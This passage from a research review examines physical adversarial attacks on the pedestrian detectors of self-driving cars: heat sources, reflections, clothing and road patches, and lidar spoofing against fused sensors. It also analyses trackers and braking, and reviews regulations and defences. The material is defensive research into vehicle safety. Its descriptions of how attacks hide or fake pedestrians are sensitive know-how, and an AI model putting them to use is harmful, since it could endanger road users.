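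Reflections were much less effective in motion than in the simulations. In stationary tests they deceived Faster R-CNN every time. When the robot drove towards the heat source at 2.5 km/h, slower than walking pace, they succeeded 76% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 28% against YOLOv5 and 24% against YOLOv8. The reflection moves and changes size as the camera approaches, so an attacker would have to keep adjusting the source. The researchers did not test reflections at driving speed because the source had to be so close to the camera that they feared a collision. Reflections are therefore the attack least proven on the road, although they scored 98.0% against a fused detector in edited images.

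The attacks that created false pedestrians generally required a heat source within a few metres of the camera. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that larger hot surfaces could work from farther away, and that sunlight or vehicle exhausts might cause similar errors by accident. They did not test a fused detector on the road or the braking decisions of a complete car.

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, an October survey of thermal attacks, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) nevertheless rate these attacks as highly practical. They warn that a false thermal signal may decide the outcome if a car trusts thermal detections when the colour image is dark. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from the same study and from tests of thermal-only detectors. They list fusion's reliance on a deceived thermal camera as one of the open problems.

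### Three repairs to the image processing

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a countermeasure for each of the three effects. All of them work inside the thermal camera's image processing, before any detector or fusion network receives the picture.

To counter fading, the software looks for sharp spikes at the hot end of the brightness distribution and ignores them when it assigns the greys. In the example above, it would ignore the hot object's readings and spread the greys over the range from 6,000 to 8,000 again, so the pedestrian would differ from the wall by 51 greys. In a real test, the researchers placed a heat source beside a standing pedestrian and recorded 100 images at each distance. Faster R-CNN detected the person in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. They also report that the method reduced the loss in mAP from 50% to 4%.

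They checked for side effects on 565 images that contained only harmless heat sources such as sunlight. The processed images had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to normally processed ones, where 1 means identical. This is reassuring, but structural similarity compares whole images, so a small, distant pedestrian could disappear without lowering it much. Comparing detection rates would have been a better test.

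The countermeasure for calibration counts how long the drift estimate for each pixel has been rising continuously. Real drift fluctuates, while a steady hot object keeps pushing the estimate up. When the count reaches a limit, the software stops updating that pixel until the estimate falls again. This removed the silhouette in a recording from one of the cameras. To check that the countermeasure did not erase real people, the researchers had a pedestrian stand in front of the camera for five minutes. Small body movements kept interrupting the rise, so the software paused its updates for only 3.6 seconds in total. Faster R-CNN still detected the person with 92% confidence.

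To remove reflections, the software searches for spots much hotter than a human body and darkens the point on the opposite side of the image centre, where a reflection would appear. In the researchers' tests, this suppressed every false pedestrian. People are not hot enough to trigger the correction, but it could make a real pedestrian fainter if they stood where a reflection would appear, for example opposite a hot exhaust in the image. The researchers do not report testing this case. A lens hood would avoid the problem by blocking some reflections before they form, but it would narrow the field of view.

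These first results are promising but leave two large gaps. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested the repairs only on thermal images, so nobody has shown how much of the fused detectors' performance the repairs restore. They also report no adaptive attack. Each repair responds to one sign of manipulation: a spike in the brightness distribution, a steadily rising drift estimate or an unusually hot spot. An attacker who knew these signs would try to avoid them, and success against the original heat source does not show how well the repairs would work against such an attacker.

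Aaryan and Zhou identify a further risk that even perfect repairs would not remove. A warm object with roughly a person's shape and temperature produces a correct thermal image, so the camera's processing has no error to repair. At night the colour camera may not help tell this decoy from a person either, because a real pedestrian in dark clothes can be just as invisible in its image.

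## Do lidar and radar make the car harder to deceive?

Visible and thermal cameras record how bright a surface is, while lidar and radar record where it is. Radar also records how fast it is approaching. To deceive lidar and radar as well as the cameras, an attacker needs more than a printed or heated pattern.

### What lidar and radar measure

A lidar calculates the distance to a surface from the time its laser pulse takes to return:

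d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. An echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds. The lidar repeats this in many directions and produces a point cloud, a set of positions in space from which a detector recognises objects by their shape. A printed shirt may return a stronger echo in some places than in others, but the echoes still come from the same positions as those from a plain shirt.

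Few lidar points land on a distant person, however. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a common research lidar with 64 beams, of which the upper 32 are a third of a degree apart. At that spacing, about 20 beams hit a 1.8-metre adult at 15 metres, six at 50 metres and three at 100 metres.

An automotive radar transmits radio waves in chirps, during which the frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies grows with distance. If the chirp rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, the difference for an object 30 metres away is 6 megahertz. Movement towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency, through the Doppler effect, so the radar can measure that speed directly. It can't measure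 sideways movement this way. Walking straight across the car's path hardly changes a person's distance from the radar, so the radar measures nearly the same speed for them as for a stationary object.

Attackers can create false echoes with lasers or radio transmitters, but this takes special equipment. It is often unnecessary, because the car's neural network interprets the echoes, and an attacker can cause it to misinterpret them even when the sensor measures correctly.

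### The case for fusion as a defence

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents the security argument for combining sensors, then challenges it. The argument assumes that nobody can deceive every sensor at the same time. As long as one sensor is right, some fusion method could use it to correct the result.

This argument can fail in two ways. An attacker may find an object that deceives all the sensors at once. Or the attacker may deceive only one sensor, and the car's fusion method may rely on that sensor even though a better method would not.

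Researchers have seldom tested either possibility. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found only seven that attacked fused systems. Five of those concern object detection, and two concern how a car works out its own position. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose a multi-sensor defence, but Khan and colleagues say these proposals often lack evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests.

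### One shape against camera and lidar

Cao's team started with a 3D model of an ordinary object and had a computer adjust its surface until both the lidar and camera detectors stopped reporting it. They changed the object's shape because shape affects both the point cloud and the image. A sticker barely affects a lidar, and a laser aimed at a lidar does not necessarily fool a camera's detector. The attack was white-box and targeted the software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.

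In the digital test, the researchers placed a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car in 100 recorded road scenes each. The detectors found every object in its normal shape. After the shapes were changed, both detectors missed the cone and the bench in every scene and the toy car in at least 91%. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the result. Toy cars designed for one combination of detectors also deceived the other combinations about 75% of the time.

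The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, a lidar detector found a 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box, but this test had no camera. The researchers tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, with a cone less than a sixth of its real size. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while both missed an ordinary cone at only one. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, less than the 7 metres the researchers estimate a car needs to brake from 40 km/h.

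Cao and colleagues also tested the adversarial cone in a driving simulator, where a car running Apollo hit it in all 100 runs but never hit the ordinary cone. Apollo and Autoware use fixed rules to merge two lists of finished detections, and no rule can restore an object missing from both. The researchers did not test neural networks that fuse sensor data earlier.

None of these objects was a pedestrian. Unlike a rigid cone, a walking person changes outline with every step, and clothing would have to alter that outline without hindering the wearer. The toy car was the hardest object to hide, perhaps because training data contains vast numbers of cars. People are also common in that data, so they may be harder to hide than a cone.

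Cao's team suggested that radar might make the attack harder but would not rule it out, since an object's shape also affects its radar echo. They did not test this. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, is the only study in Khan's review that attacks camera, lidar and radar together. According to Khan and colleagues, its physical objects interfered with all three sensors at once and got past the redundancy checks, and the tests included real-world recordings. The review gives no success rates, so it is evidence that such an attack is possible but not of how often it works.

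### When the camera is right and the car is still wrong

Yang and colleagues left the camera image untouched and added false points to the lidar data above the car they wanted to hide. They attacked MVX-Net, a mid-fusion detector, with access to its inner workings. The attack hid 39% of 100 cars with the fewest false points and 99% with ten times as many.

The design of MVX-Net helps explain why an intact image did not prevent this. The software projects each lidar point onto the image and attaches the visual features from that location to the point. The image therefore adds detail to the lidar data but does not produce its own detections. A car with a separate camera detector could still have detected the vehicle.

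This was a digital test on recorded scenes, although the researchers allowed only points that could lie on the lidar's real beams. Distant cars were easier to hide than near ones, which the researchers attribute to their having fewer genuine points. A pedestrian returns fewer points than a car at the same distance, so people might be easier to hide as well, but the study tested only cars.

An attacker can also choose false lidar points that match the camera image. A box drawn around an object in an image shows the object's direction but not its distance. The same box could contain a car 1.5 metres high at 30 metres or one 1.65 metres high at 33 metres. The possible positions lie in a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera. False points inside this region can indicate a wrong distance without contradicting the image.

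Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on three lidar-only designs and five camera-lidar models, which combined the sensors at different stages, from features to the tracking of objects over time. The attack compromised every class of system and required no knowledge of the detection software, which makes it more worrying in that respect than Yang's white-box attack. However, Yang's team argues that randomly placed points within the camera's view do not reliably deceive a detector, which is why they calculated where to put theirs.

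### The results on pedestrians

The best evidence about pedestrians comes from attacks on the camera alone. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar detectors with printed patterns while leaving the lidar data unchanged. These detectors generally rely more on lidar than on the camera, so a corrupted image might have little effect on them.

The researchers first mapped where each detector was vulnerable. They let a computer alter any part of the image but penalised every alteration, so changes remained only where they lowered the detection scores most. For four of the six detectors, these places were mainly on the objects themselves. The other two were vulnerable across the whole scene, including the empty road.

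A patch on the road then had very different effects. The table gives the average precision for pedestrians, with a camera-only detector for comparison.

| Detector | Sensors | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Camera and lidar | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Camera and lidar | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| TransFusion | Camera and lidar | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| DeepInteraction | Camera and lidar | 0.989 | 0.989 |
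| UVTR | Camera and lidar | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| PointAugmenting | Camera and lidar | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| BEVFormer | Camera only | 0.650 | 0.605 |

With the patch, the two vulnerable detectors found pedestrians less reliably than a detector with no lidar. The patch did not make the other four less reliable. The way a car combines its sensors can therefore affect how easily it is deceived more than the choice of sensors does.

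A patch attached to the target worked against all six, lowering the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. The road patch is more troubling for pedestrians because it can hide people who are carrying nothing unusual. But the researchers designed it for a particular place and a stationary car, such as one at a junction, and they had full access to each detector, so the results do not show that one patch would affect every passing car.

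For their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people crossing a closed road and put the images into 30 frames of an existing driving dataset. The people stood in roughly the same places as the pedestrians in the original frames, so the researchers kept the original lidar data. Without the patch, the detector's average confidence score was 0.672, almost the same as for the original frames, which suggests that the substitution worked. With the patch, the three scores fell to 0.194, 0.219 and 0.237. At a confidence threshold of 0.6 the detector would miss all three people, but at 0.2 it would still find two.

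Keeping the old lidar data is a reasonable shortcut because a flat print hardly changes a point cloud. But no lidar recorded these people or the patch, and three people in 30 frames is a small sample.

Khan and colleagues tried the opposite attack, faking a pedestrian. They inserted a picture of a person into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car in the same scene. They proposed producing the two signals with an infrared projector and a lidar-spoofing device, but they simulated the results instead of using either device.

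The simulation is weak evidence even about the software. Khan's team calls the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper lists it among the algorithms that process lidar data. If it used only the point cloud, the inserted picture had no effect on the result. The false points were also designed to match the density and distribution of points on real pedestrians, so a working detector should have reported a person there.

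### Does radar rescue a bad camera image?

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to five systems when either the camera or the radar gives bad data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to every part of the scene.

The researchers corrupted one sensor at a time in recordings from nuScenes, the driving dataset Cheng's team also used. They corrupted the camera image in eight ways: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and one distortion from an extra lens. For radar, they falsified distances, removed points or added ghost points. The table shows changes relative to clean data, because the clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests. It gives the change in mean average precision for the two detection systems and in average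 distance error for the other three.

| System | Measure | Weakest vertical blur | Strongest vertical blur | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% ghost points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Precision | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN | Precision | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
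| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

The camera tests include two versions of RC-PDA, and the table uses the one with the smaller error on clean images. The 251% increase comes from the worst-affected system, although Zhou and colleagues mention it as if it applied to distance estimation in general.

Corrupting the camera did more harm than corrupting the radar. Even the weakest vertical blur reduced detection more than any of the radar changes. Adding the smallest number of ghost points slightly raised the precision of both detection systems, so differences of one or two percent probably mean little.

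The researchers attribute the gap to how these systems use radar. A camera image covers the whole scene densely, while the radar provides only scattered points. The detection software typically proposes objects from the image first, then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. It therefore discards most false radar points before they can affect the detections.

The same filter limits how much radar can help. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software has no proposal to match with the radar points on that person, and it may discard those points too. Such a car resists radar attacks partly because it gives radar little influence, so its resistance doesn't make radar a good backup for the camera.

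The comparison has other limits. Blur and missing radar points have no common scale for comparing their severity. None of the changes was tailored to a detector, so a deliberate attack on the radar might do more harm. The scores average over many kinds of objects, with no separate result for pedestrians, so an attacker who removed only the few radar points on one person would hardly change them.

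### Deciding which sensor to trust

Zhou and colleagues advise designers to estimate continuously how reliable each sensor is and to reduce a sensor's weight gradually as its data get worse. Waiting for a clear sign of attack would be too late, since moderate blur already did much of the damage. A sensor's own confidence is not enough either, because a deceived detector can be confidently wrong. They therefore suggest comparing the sensors' distance estimates with a measure of disagreement:

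e = |d_C − d_R| / (σ_C + σ_R)

Here d_C and d_R are the camera's and the radar's distance estimates, and σ_C and σ_R are the uncertainties of those estimates. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Suppose the camera estimates that a pedestrian is 30 metres away, give or take 3, and the radar estimates 20 metres, give or take 0.5. The disagreement is 10 / 3.5, or about 2.9. If the camera's estimate were 21 metres, the disagreement would be about 0.3.

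A large value shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. To identify the faulty sensor, the researchers suggest also comparing both estimates with a prediction from earlier frames. If the pedestrian was 21 metres away a tenth of a second ago and the car is travelling at 36 km/h, they should now be about 20 metres away, so the radar is more likely to be right. When one sensor becomes unusable, the car could switch to software that relies mainly on the other. If the camera were blinded, that software would have to recognise pedestrians largely from coarse radar echoes.

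Zhou's team offered this as design advice but did not build or test it. Comparing distances would not have exposed Cao's cone either, because both detectors missed it.

### Adding lidar or radar to a thermal camera

None of these attack studies tested a car that also had a thermal camera, so any conclusion about such a car must be inferred from how the sensors work. Lidar looks most useful against the false pedestrians that Bhupathiraju and colleagues created with heat. These are silhouettes left by calibration and reflections in the lens, and they exist only inside the thermal camera, so where the thermal image shows a person 10 metres ahead, a lidar would measure empty road.

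Lidar should also help against clothing that deceives both cameras, because the wearer still has a human shape. When Zhu and colleagues physically tested such clothing, the visible and thermal detectors failed together in 25.6% to 61.2% of images. If a separate lidar detector missed 10% of the same people and its errors were independent of theirs, all three would fail together in only 2.6% to 6.1% of images. This assumes that the car brakes when any one detector finds a person and that the clothing does not affect the lidar. The second assumption needs testing because the garment contains reflective film, which could send some laser pulses away from the sensor.

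A thermal camera could make radar more useful at night. In a camera-radar system that discards radar points without a matching proposal, the thermal image could supply the proposal for a pedestrian the visible camera misses in the dark. A printed patch like the one Cheng's team put on the road would also have little effect on the thermal image. But a network that merges thermal and lidar features could be as vulnerable to a corrupted thermal image as the two BEVFusion detectors were to a corrupted visible one.

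Lidar cannot expose a warm, solid decoy shaped like a person, because its measurements would match the thermal image. If the decoy stands in the lane, the car should brake for it anyway. If it stands at the kerb, the car may slow down unnecessarily, as it would for a pedestrian who might cross.

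## Would a missed detection cause a collision on the road?

A car's camera takes ten or more pictures a second, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one picture may find them in the next. A collision becomes likely only if the detector keeps missing the pedestrian until the car can no longer stop in time. How long that takes depends on the car's speed and on the software between the detector and the brakes.

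### From the detector to the brakes

The detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one moving object. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where a pedestrian should be in the next frame from their last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new box. If one box is missing, the tracker uses the prediction in its place. The planner uses the tracked objects to decide whether the car must slow down, and the controller turns that decision into braking. Khan and colleagues point out that each of these stages relies on the output of the one before, so an error can pass through all of them.

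A tracker starts following an object after a set number of detections in a row and drops it after a set number of misses in a row. These two settings determine how many detection errors it can tolerate. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives them for three trackers. The settings are four detections and six misses in the driving system Baidu Apollo, three and five in Autoware.AI, and four and 40 in a tracker from a research paper.

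In physical tests, detectors missed people in the adversarial clothing made by Zhu and colleagues 71% of the time on average. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of ten misses in a row would be

0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The chance of six in a row, enough for Apollo's tracker to drop the person, would be about 13%.

That calculation applies to a pedestrian whom the car is already tracking. If tracking has not started, the odds favour the attacker, because the tracker needs four detections in a row to start. With a 29% chance of detection in each frame, the chance of detecting the pedestrian in four given frames in a row is only 0.7% (0.29⁴). The chance of getting four in a row at some point in 20 frames (two seconds at ten frames per second) is about 8.5%. For ordinary clothing, with a miss rate of about 14%, it is over 99%. Engineers could let the tracker start after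 fewer detections, but then a brief false detection would also be more likely to trigger the brakes.

In practice, a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely, because a person's distance, angle and lighting barely change in a tenth of a second. Suppose the detector has a 71% chance of missing the person in the first frame and, after each miss, a 95% chance of missing them again in the next. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.71 × 0.95⁹, or about 45%. If misses always came in long blocks, the probability would approach 71%.

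The outfit that Zhou, Chan and colleagues designed for walking sequences gives some evidence of this. It hid its wearer in 86.2% of frames from physical tests and throughout 39.6% of clips. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a clip would have to be about six frames long to produce both rates.

Correlation also helps the car, because detections come in blocks as well. With the same average miss rate and the same 95%, correlation raises the chance of four detections in a row, starting at any given frame, from 0.7% to about 20%. An average miss rate is therefore not enough to calculate the risk of a collision. Zhu and colleagues sampled their videos at one frame per second and reported averages over all distances and angles, so the length of the blocks is unknown.

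### Where the car can still stop

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m |
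| 73 km/h | 10.1 m | 29.4 m | 39.5 m |

The last row is the top speed for pedestrian braking under the US standard, FMVSS No. 127.

Zhu and colleagues filmed their clothing from 2 to 15 metres away. At 30 km/h, the part of that range that matters most is between 15 and 9 metres, which the car covers in 0.7 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car needs at least 21 metres to stop, so if it first reacted to the pedestrian at 15 metres, it would still hit them, at about 32 km/h rather than 50. Even the digital tests of the clothing went no further than 20 metres.

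The physical results are therefore more direct evidence of danger in slow traffic than on faster roads. At 50 km/h, they show that the clothing could keep a car from slowing down before impact, but they don't show that it would hide the wearer from far enough away for the car to stop.

### Errors carried through to the brakes

Wang and colleagues traced the effects of detection errors from the detector through to the brakes, first for attacks on stop signs. They printed five published attacks on full-size signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output often enough to match those measurements and let the tracker, planner and brakes respond. The simulated car drove at 40, 48 and 56 km/h.

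The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, yet none made the car run a stop sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for ordinary signs. They worked mainly at long range, and the detector detected the sign again before the car had to start braking. With one attack, the detection rate was only 38% at 20 to 25 metres but 90% at 15 to 20 metres, and a car at 48 km/h needed about 15 metres to brake.

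The highest success rate, 71.2% against YOLOv2, is the average miss rate over nine stretches of road. The same average for the ordinary sign is 66.4%, so most of the misses would probably have happened without the attack. YOLOv2 detected neither sign beyond 20 metres.

The team then redesigned the patterns for the distances that decide whether the car stops. This raised the rate at which the car ran the stop sign by about 70 percentage points on average. Changing the tracker did not prevent these failures. Even with the tracker that keeps a lost object for 40 frames, the car ran the sign in every test with hard braking, probably because the tracker had rarely collected the four detections it needed to start tracking.

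To test the pedestrian case, Wang and colleagues edited Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern into videos they had recorded on a road, then repeated the simulation. Each figure in the table is the share of ten runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, with the original pattern first and the redesigned one second.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
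| 48 km/h | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 56 km/h | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

On average, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. For YOLOv3 at 40 km/h, the redesign raised the miss rate from 32% to 88% at 15 to 20 metres and from 4% to 34% at 10 to 15 metres, and collisions rose from none to half of the runs. Closer than 10 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time or nearly every time, but by then the car was too close to stop.

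This is the best available evidence that a pattern on clothing could cause a collision, but it probably overstates the pattern's effect. The comparison doesn't include ordinary clothing. In the stop-sign tests, the team excluded speeds at which the car also ran ordinary signs, which removed YOLOv2 at 48 and 56 km/h. The pedestrian results include YOLOv2 at those speeds, where the car hit the person every time with either pattern. Without YOLOv2, the average for the original pattern falls from 47% to 33%, while the average for the redesigned one stays at 82%.

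The simulated car also relied on a single camera in daylight, and the simulator chose at random whether the car missed the pedestrian in each frame, independently of other frames. Nobody has published a comparable simulation for clothing that targets visible and thermal cameras together. Such clothing might be more effective than the T-shirt at night, when a car depends on the thermal camera, or less effective if the car also has radar.

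### Tests with cars on sale

Carmakers keep their detectors secret, unlike the openly available ones in research papers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on four commercial car models. The tests covered only traffic signs, and the cars drove at just 8 km/h. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and car, a success rate of 6.67%.

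This is partly because three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must work from the moment the sign comes into view. A false sign only has to deceive the car briefly, because the car then remembers it. A pedestrian tracker has a similar asymmetry, but its memory is shorter because people move. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can be at the kerb one second and in the lane the next, so a remembered position soon becomes useless.

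The low success rate suggests that laboratory rates may not apply to cars on sale, but it does not show that these cars' pedestrian detection is as resistant as their sign detection. Carmakers may use different networks for signs and for people, and attackers who had studied a particular model might do better than the published patterns did.

### Closed-loop tests with pedestrians

In a closed-loop test, the car's reaction changes what its sensors record next. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues ran such a test in the driving simulator CARLA for *Dynamic Deception* (2026), using clothing that imitated a stop sign instead of hiding the wearer. A single pedestrian wearing the pattern had no effect on the car in ten runs, although the pattern did push the detector towards reporting a stop sign. Two pedestrians each wearing part of the pattern also failed to stop the car while they stood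 still. When they moved to stay in the camera's view, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

The pattern worked when the researchers put it on a signpost or enlarged the pedestrian to an unrealistic size, so a single shirt was too small. They also describe an earlier simulated attack in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothing made the driving software Transfuser speed up and hit the person. They criticise that test because the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, facing the car, and did not move as it approached. This gave the camera a large, steady view of the pattern, which it would rarely get from a person crossing the road.

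Other recent tests measure driving but provide less evidence about pedestrians. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against planning software on recorded drives. The patches raised the share of cases in which one planner came unsafely close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. A patch of random texture also had a 100% attack success rate against one of the planners, but that planner's collision rate did not change. A high attack success rate therefore does not always mean more collisions, even when it is measured on the planner and not just the detector.

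Overall driving scores have a similar weakness. *AD²* (2026), which tested attacks on two driving models in CARLA, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that finishes the route but hits one person scores 100 × 0.5 = 50, the same as a car that completes only half the route but commits no violations. Researchers therefore have to report pedestrian collisions separately to judge an attack on pedestrian detection.

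*AD²* also describes tests with a real vehicle as expensive and demanding, and the physical tests so far are modest. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wearing a printed patch stood still while a phone in an approaching car filmed them from 20 metres away until the car reached them. The car drove at about 7 km/h and could have stopped in little more than a metre, so missed detections at 10 or 20 metres would hardly matter. The test recorded images without any automatic braking.

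A more realistic set-up exists for ordinary safety tests. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers pulled a child-sized dummy from behind a parked vehicle into the path of a van with three cameras. They repeated the scene without the dummy as a control, and used the recordings to evaluate their driving models. Repeating the scene using a car that brakes for itself, with the dummy in ordinary and then adversarial clothing, would resolve much of what the simulations leave open, but no such test was run in these studies.

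### Who would do this, and why?

Someone who wears adversarial clothing near traffic mainly endangers themselves. They seem to have little to gain, unless they hope to claim compensation for a collision, and they could step in front of a car for that without special clothes. A more plausible wearer wants to avoid surveillance cameras and is not thinking about cars. Clothing sold for privacy could still put its owner at risk near traffic, particularly from a car that uses a similar detector, so the person who designs or sells it may endanger others without intending to.

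Someone who places an object by the road can leave, and the object can hide other people from the detector. Cheng and colleagues hid people with a road patch, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues did so with heat sources. The victims and the driver might not notice a heat source. These attacks suit someone who wants to cause harm or discredit a company, though dropping an obstacle on the road is simpler and does not depend on the car's software.

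A false pedestrian detection can do harm by making a car brake suddenly. Suppose two cars drive at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, about 14 metres. The first brakes at 7 m/s² after a false detection, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. With a two-second gap, it would stop in time.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measured this kind of false braking in CARLA, but it used falsified data shared between vehicles, not a physical object or a false pedestrian. A nonexistent obstacle in the lane made the car brake on 9 of 12 clear roads, slowing it by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, or about 0.33 g. Making a real stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. A false pedestrian would have to last long enough for the tracker to accept it, so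 a steady silhouette in a thermal image is more dangerous than a reflection that flickers as the car moves.

### Malicious cases and ordinary failures

There appear to be no public records of anyone causing a crash with adversarial clothing, a printed patch or a heat source. This is only moderately reassuring, because an investigator who finds that a car missed a pedestrian has little reason to suspect the person's shirt, and a heat source may be gone by the time anyone looks.

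People have interfered with driverless cars on purpose, but by simpler means. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. People have also held up robotaxis by standing in front of them, and the cars correctly detected them and stopped, as they should. Someone who only wants to stop a driverless car therefore doesn't need to make it detect a pedestrian who isn't there.

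Ordinary failures are much better documented than attacks. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and discarded the history of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. A better detection rate alone would not have fixed the tracking.

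Clothing can also cause failures without any attack. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviewed testing methods with 21 practitioners from one carmaker, who said that the colour of a pedestrian's clothes can blend into the background and cause the system to miss the person partly or completely. They considered an adversarial T-shirt test highly relevant for that reason. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure covers crashes of every kind and doesn't indicate that any involved an attack.

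### What the rules ask of carmakers

UN Regulation No. 155 is the only one of the four main documents on this subject that is binding law. It applies in the European Union, Japan and some other places, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, they must assess the risks, protect against them, test the protection, and monitor for attacks after the cars are on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors, which could cover a heat source aimed at a thermal camera. It is less clear whether the list covers a shirt designed to evade detection, since the shirt doesn't interfere with any electronics and the camera records it correctly.

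ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard that describes how to do this work, and many carmakers use it to meet the UN regulation. Engineers list possible attacks and rate each for potential damage and feasibility. Feasibility depends on the time, expertise, equipment, opportunity and knowledge of the vehicle that the attack requires. Adversarial clothing would rate high for damage, because someone could die, but lower for feasibility if the attacker needs access to the detector. A heat source needs less expertise and no access to the detector, so it should rate as more feasible. The manufacturer then decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

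ISO 21448 covers dangers a car can cause when nothing in it is broken. Manufacturers who follow it look for conditions that trigger these dangers, such as a dark coat at night or a wall as warm as a pedestrian, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but leaves cyberattacks to other standards. A shirt that confuses the detector by chance falls under ISO 21448, while the same shirt worn as a deliberate attack falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The engineering problem is the same, and if a company has separate safety and security teams, each could easily leave it to the other.

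ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI component, suitable training and test data, monitoring after release, and a documented argument that the component is safe enough. For a pedestrian detector, this would include evidence that it can detect people in unusual clothing and in poor images.

None of the four requires a specific test with adversarial clothing, patches or heat sources, or sets a maximum miss rate in such a test. A manufacturer may decide, based on its own risk assessment, to run one, but it does not have to publish the result. The braking tests in FMVSS No. 127 do not include a mannequin in adversarial clothing either.

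## Which defences work on the image or the detector?

No rule requires a test with adversarial objects, so protection depends on what engineers choose to build into the car. They can retrain the detector, clean each image before detection, or search the image for suspicious patterns and remove them. Researchers developed most of these defences on colour photographs and have tried only some of them on thermal images.

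A low attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to show that a defence works. The defended detector must still find people in ordinary clothes, and the defence must hold up against an attacker who knows how it works and redesigns the attack to beat it (an adaptive attack).

### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the detector's training data. Its objective is

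min over θ: E_(x,y) [ max over δ in S: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a training image, y the correct boxes, θ the weights of the detector f, and δ a change to the image from a set S of permitted changes. The loss L is large when the detector is wrong, and E is the average over the training images. For each image, a computer first searches for the permitted change that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that error and repeats the search against the improved detector.

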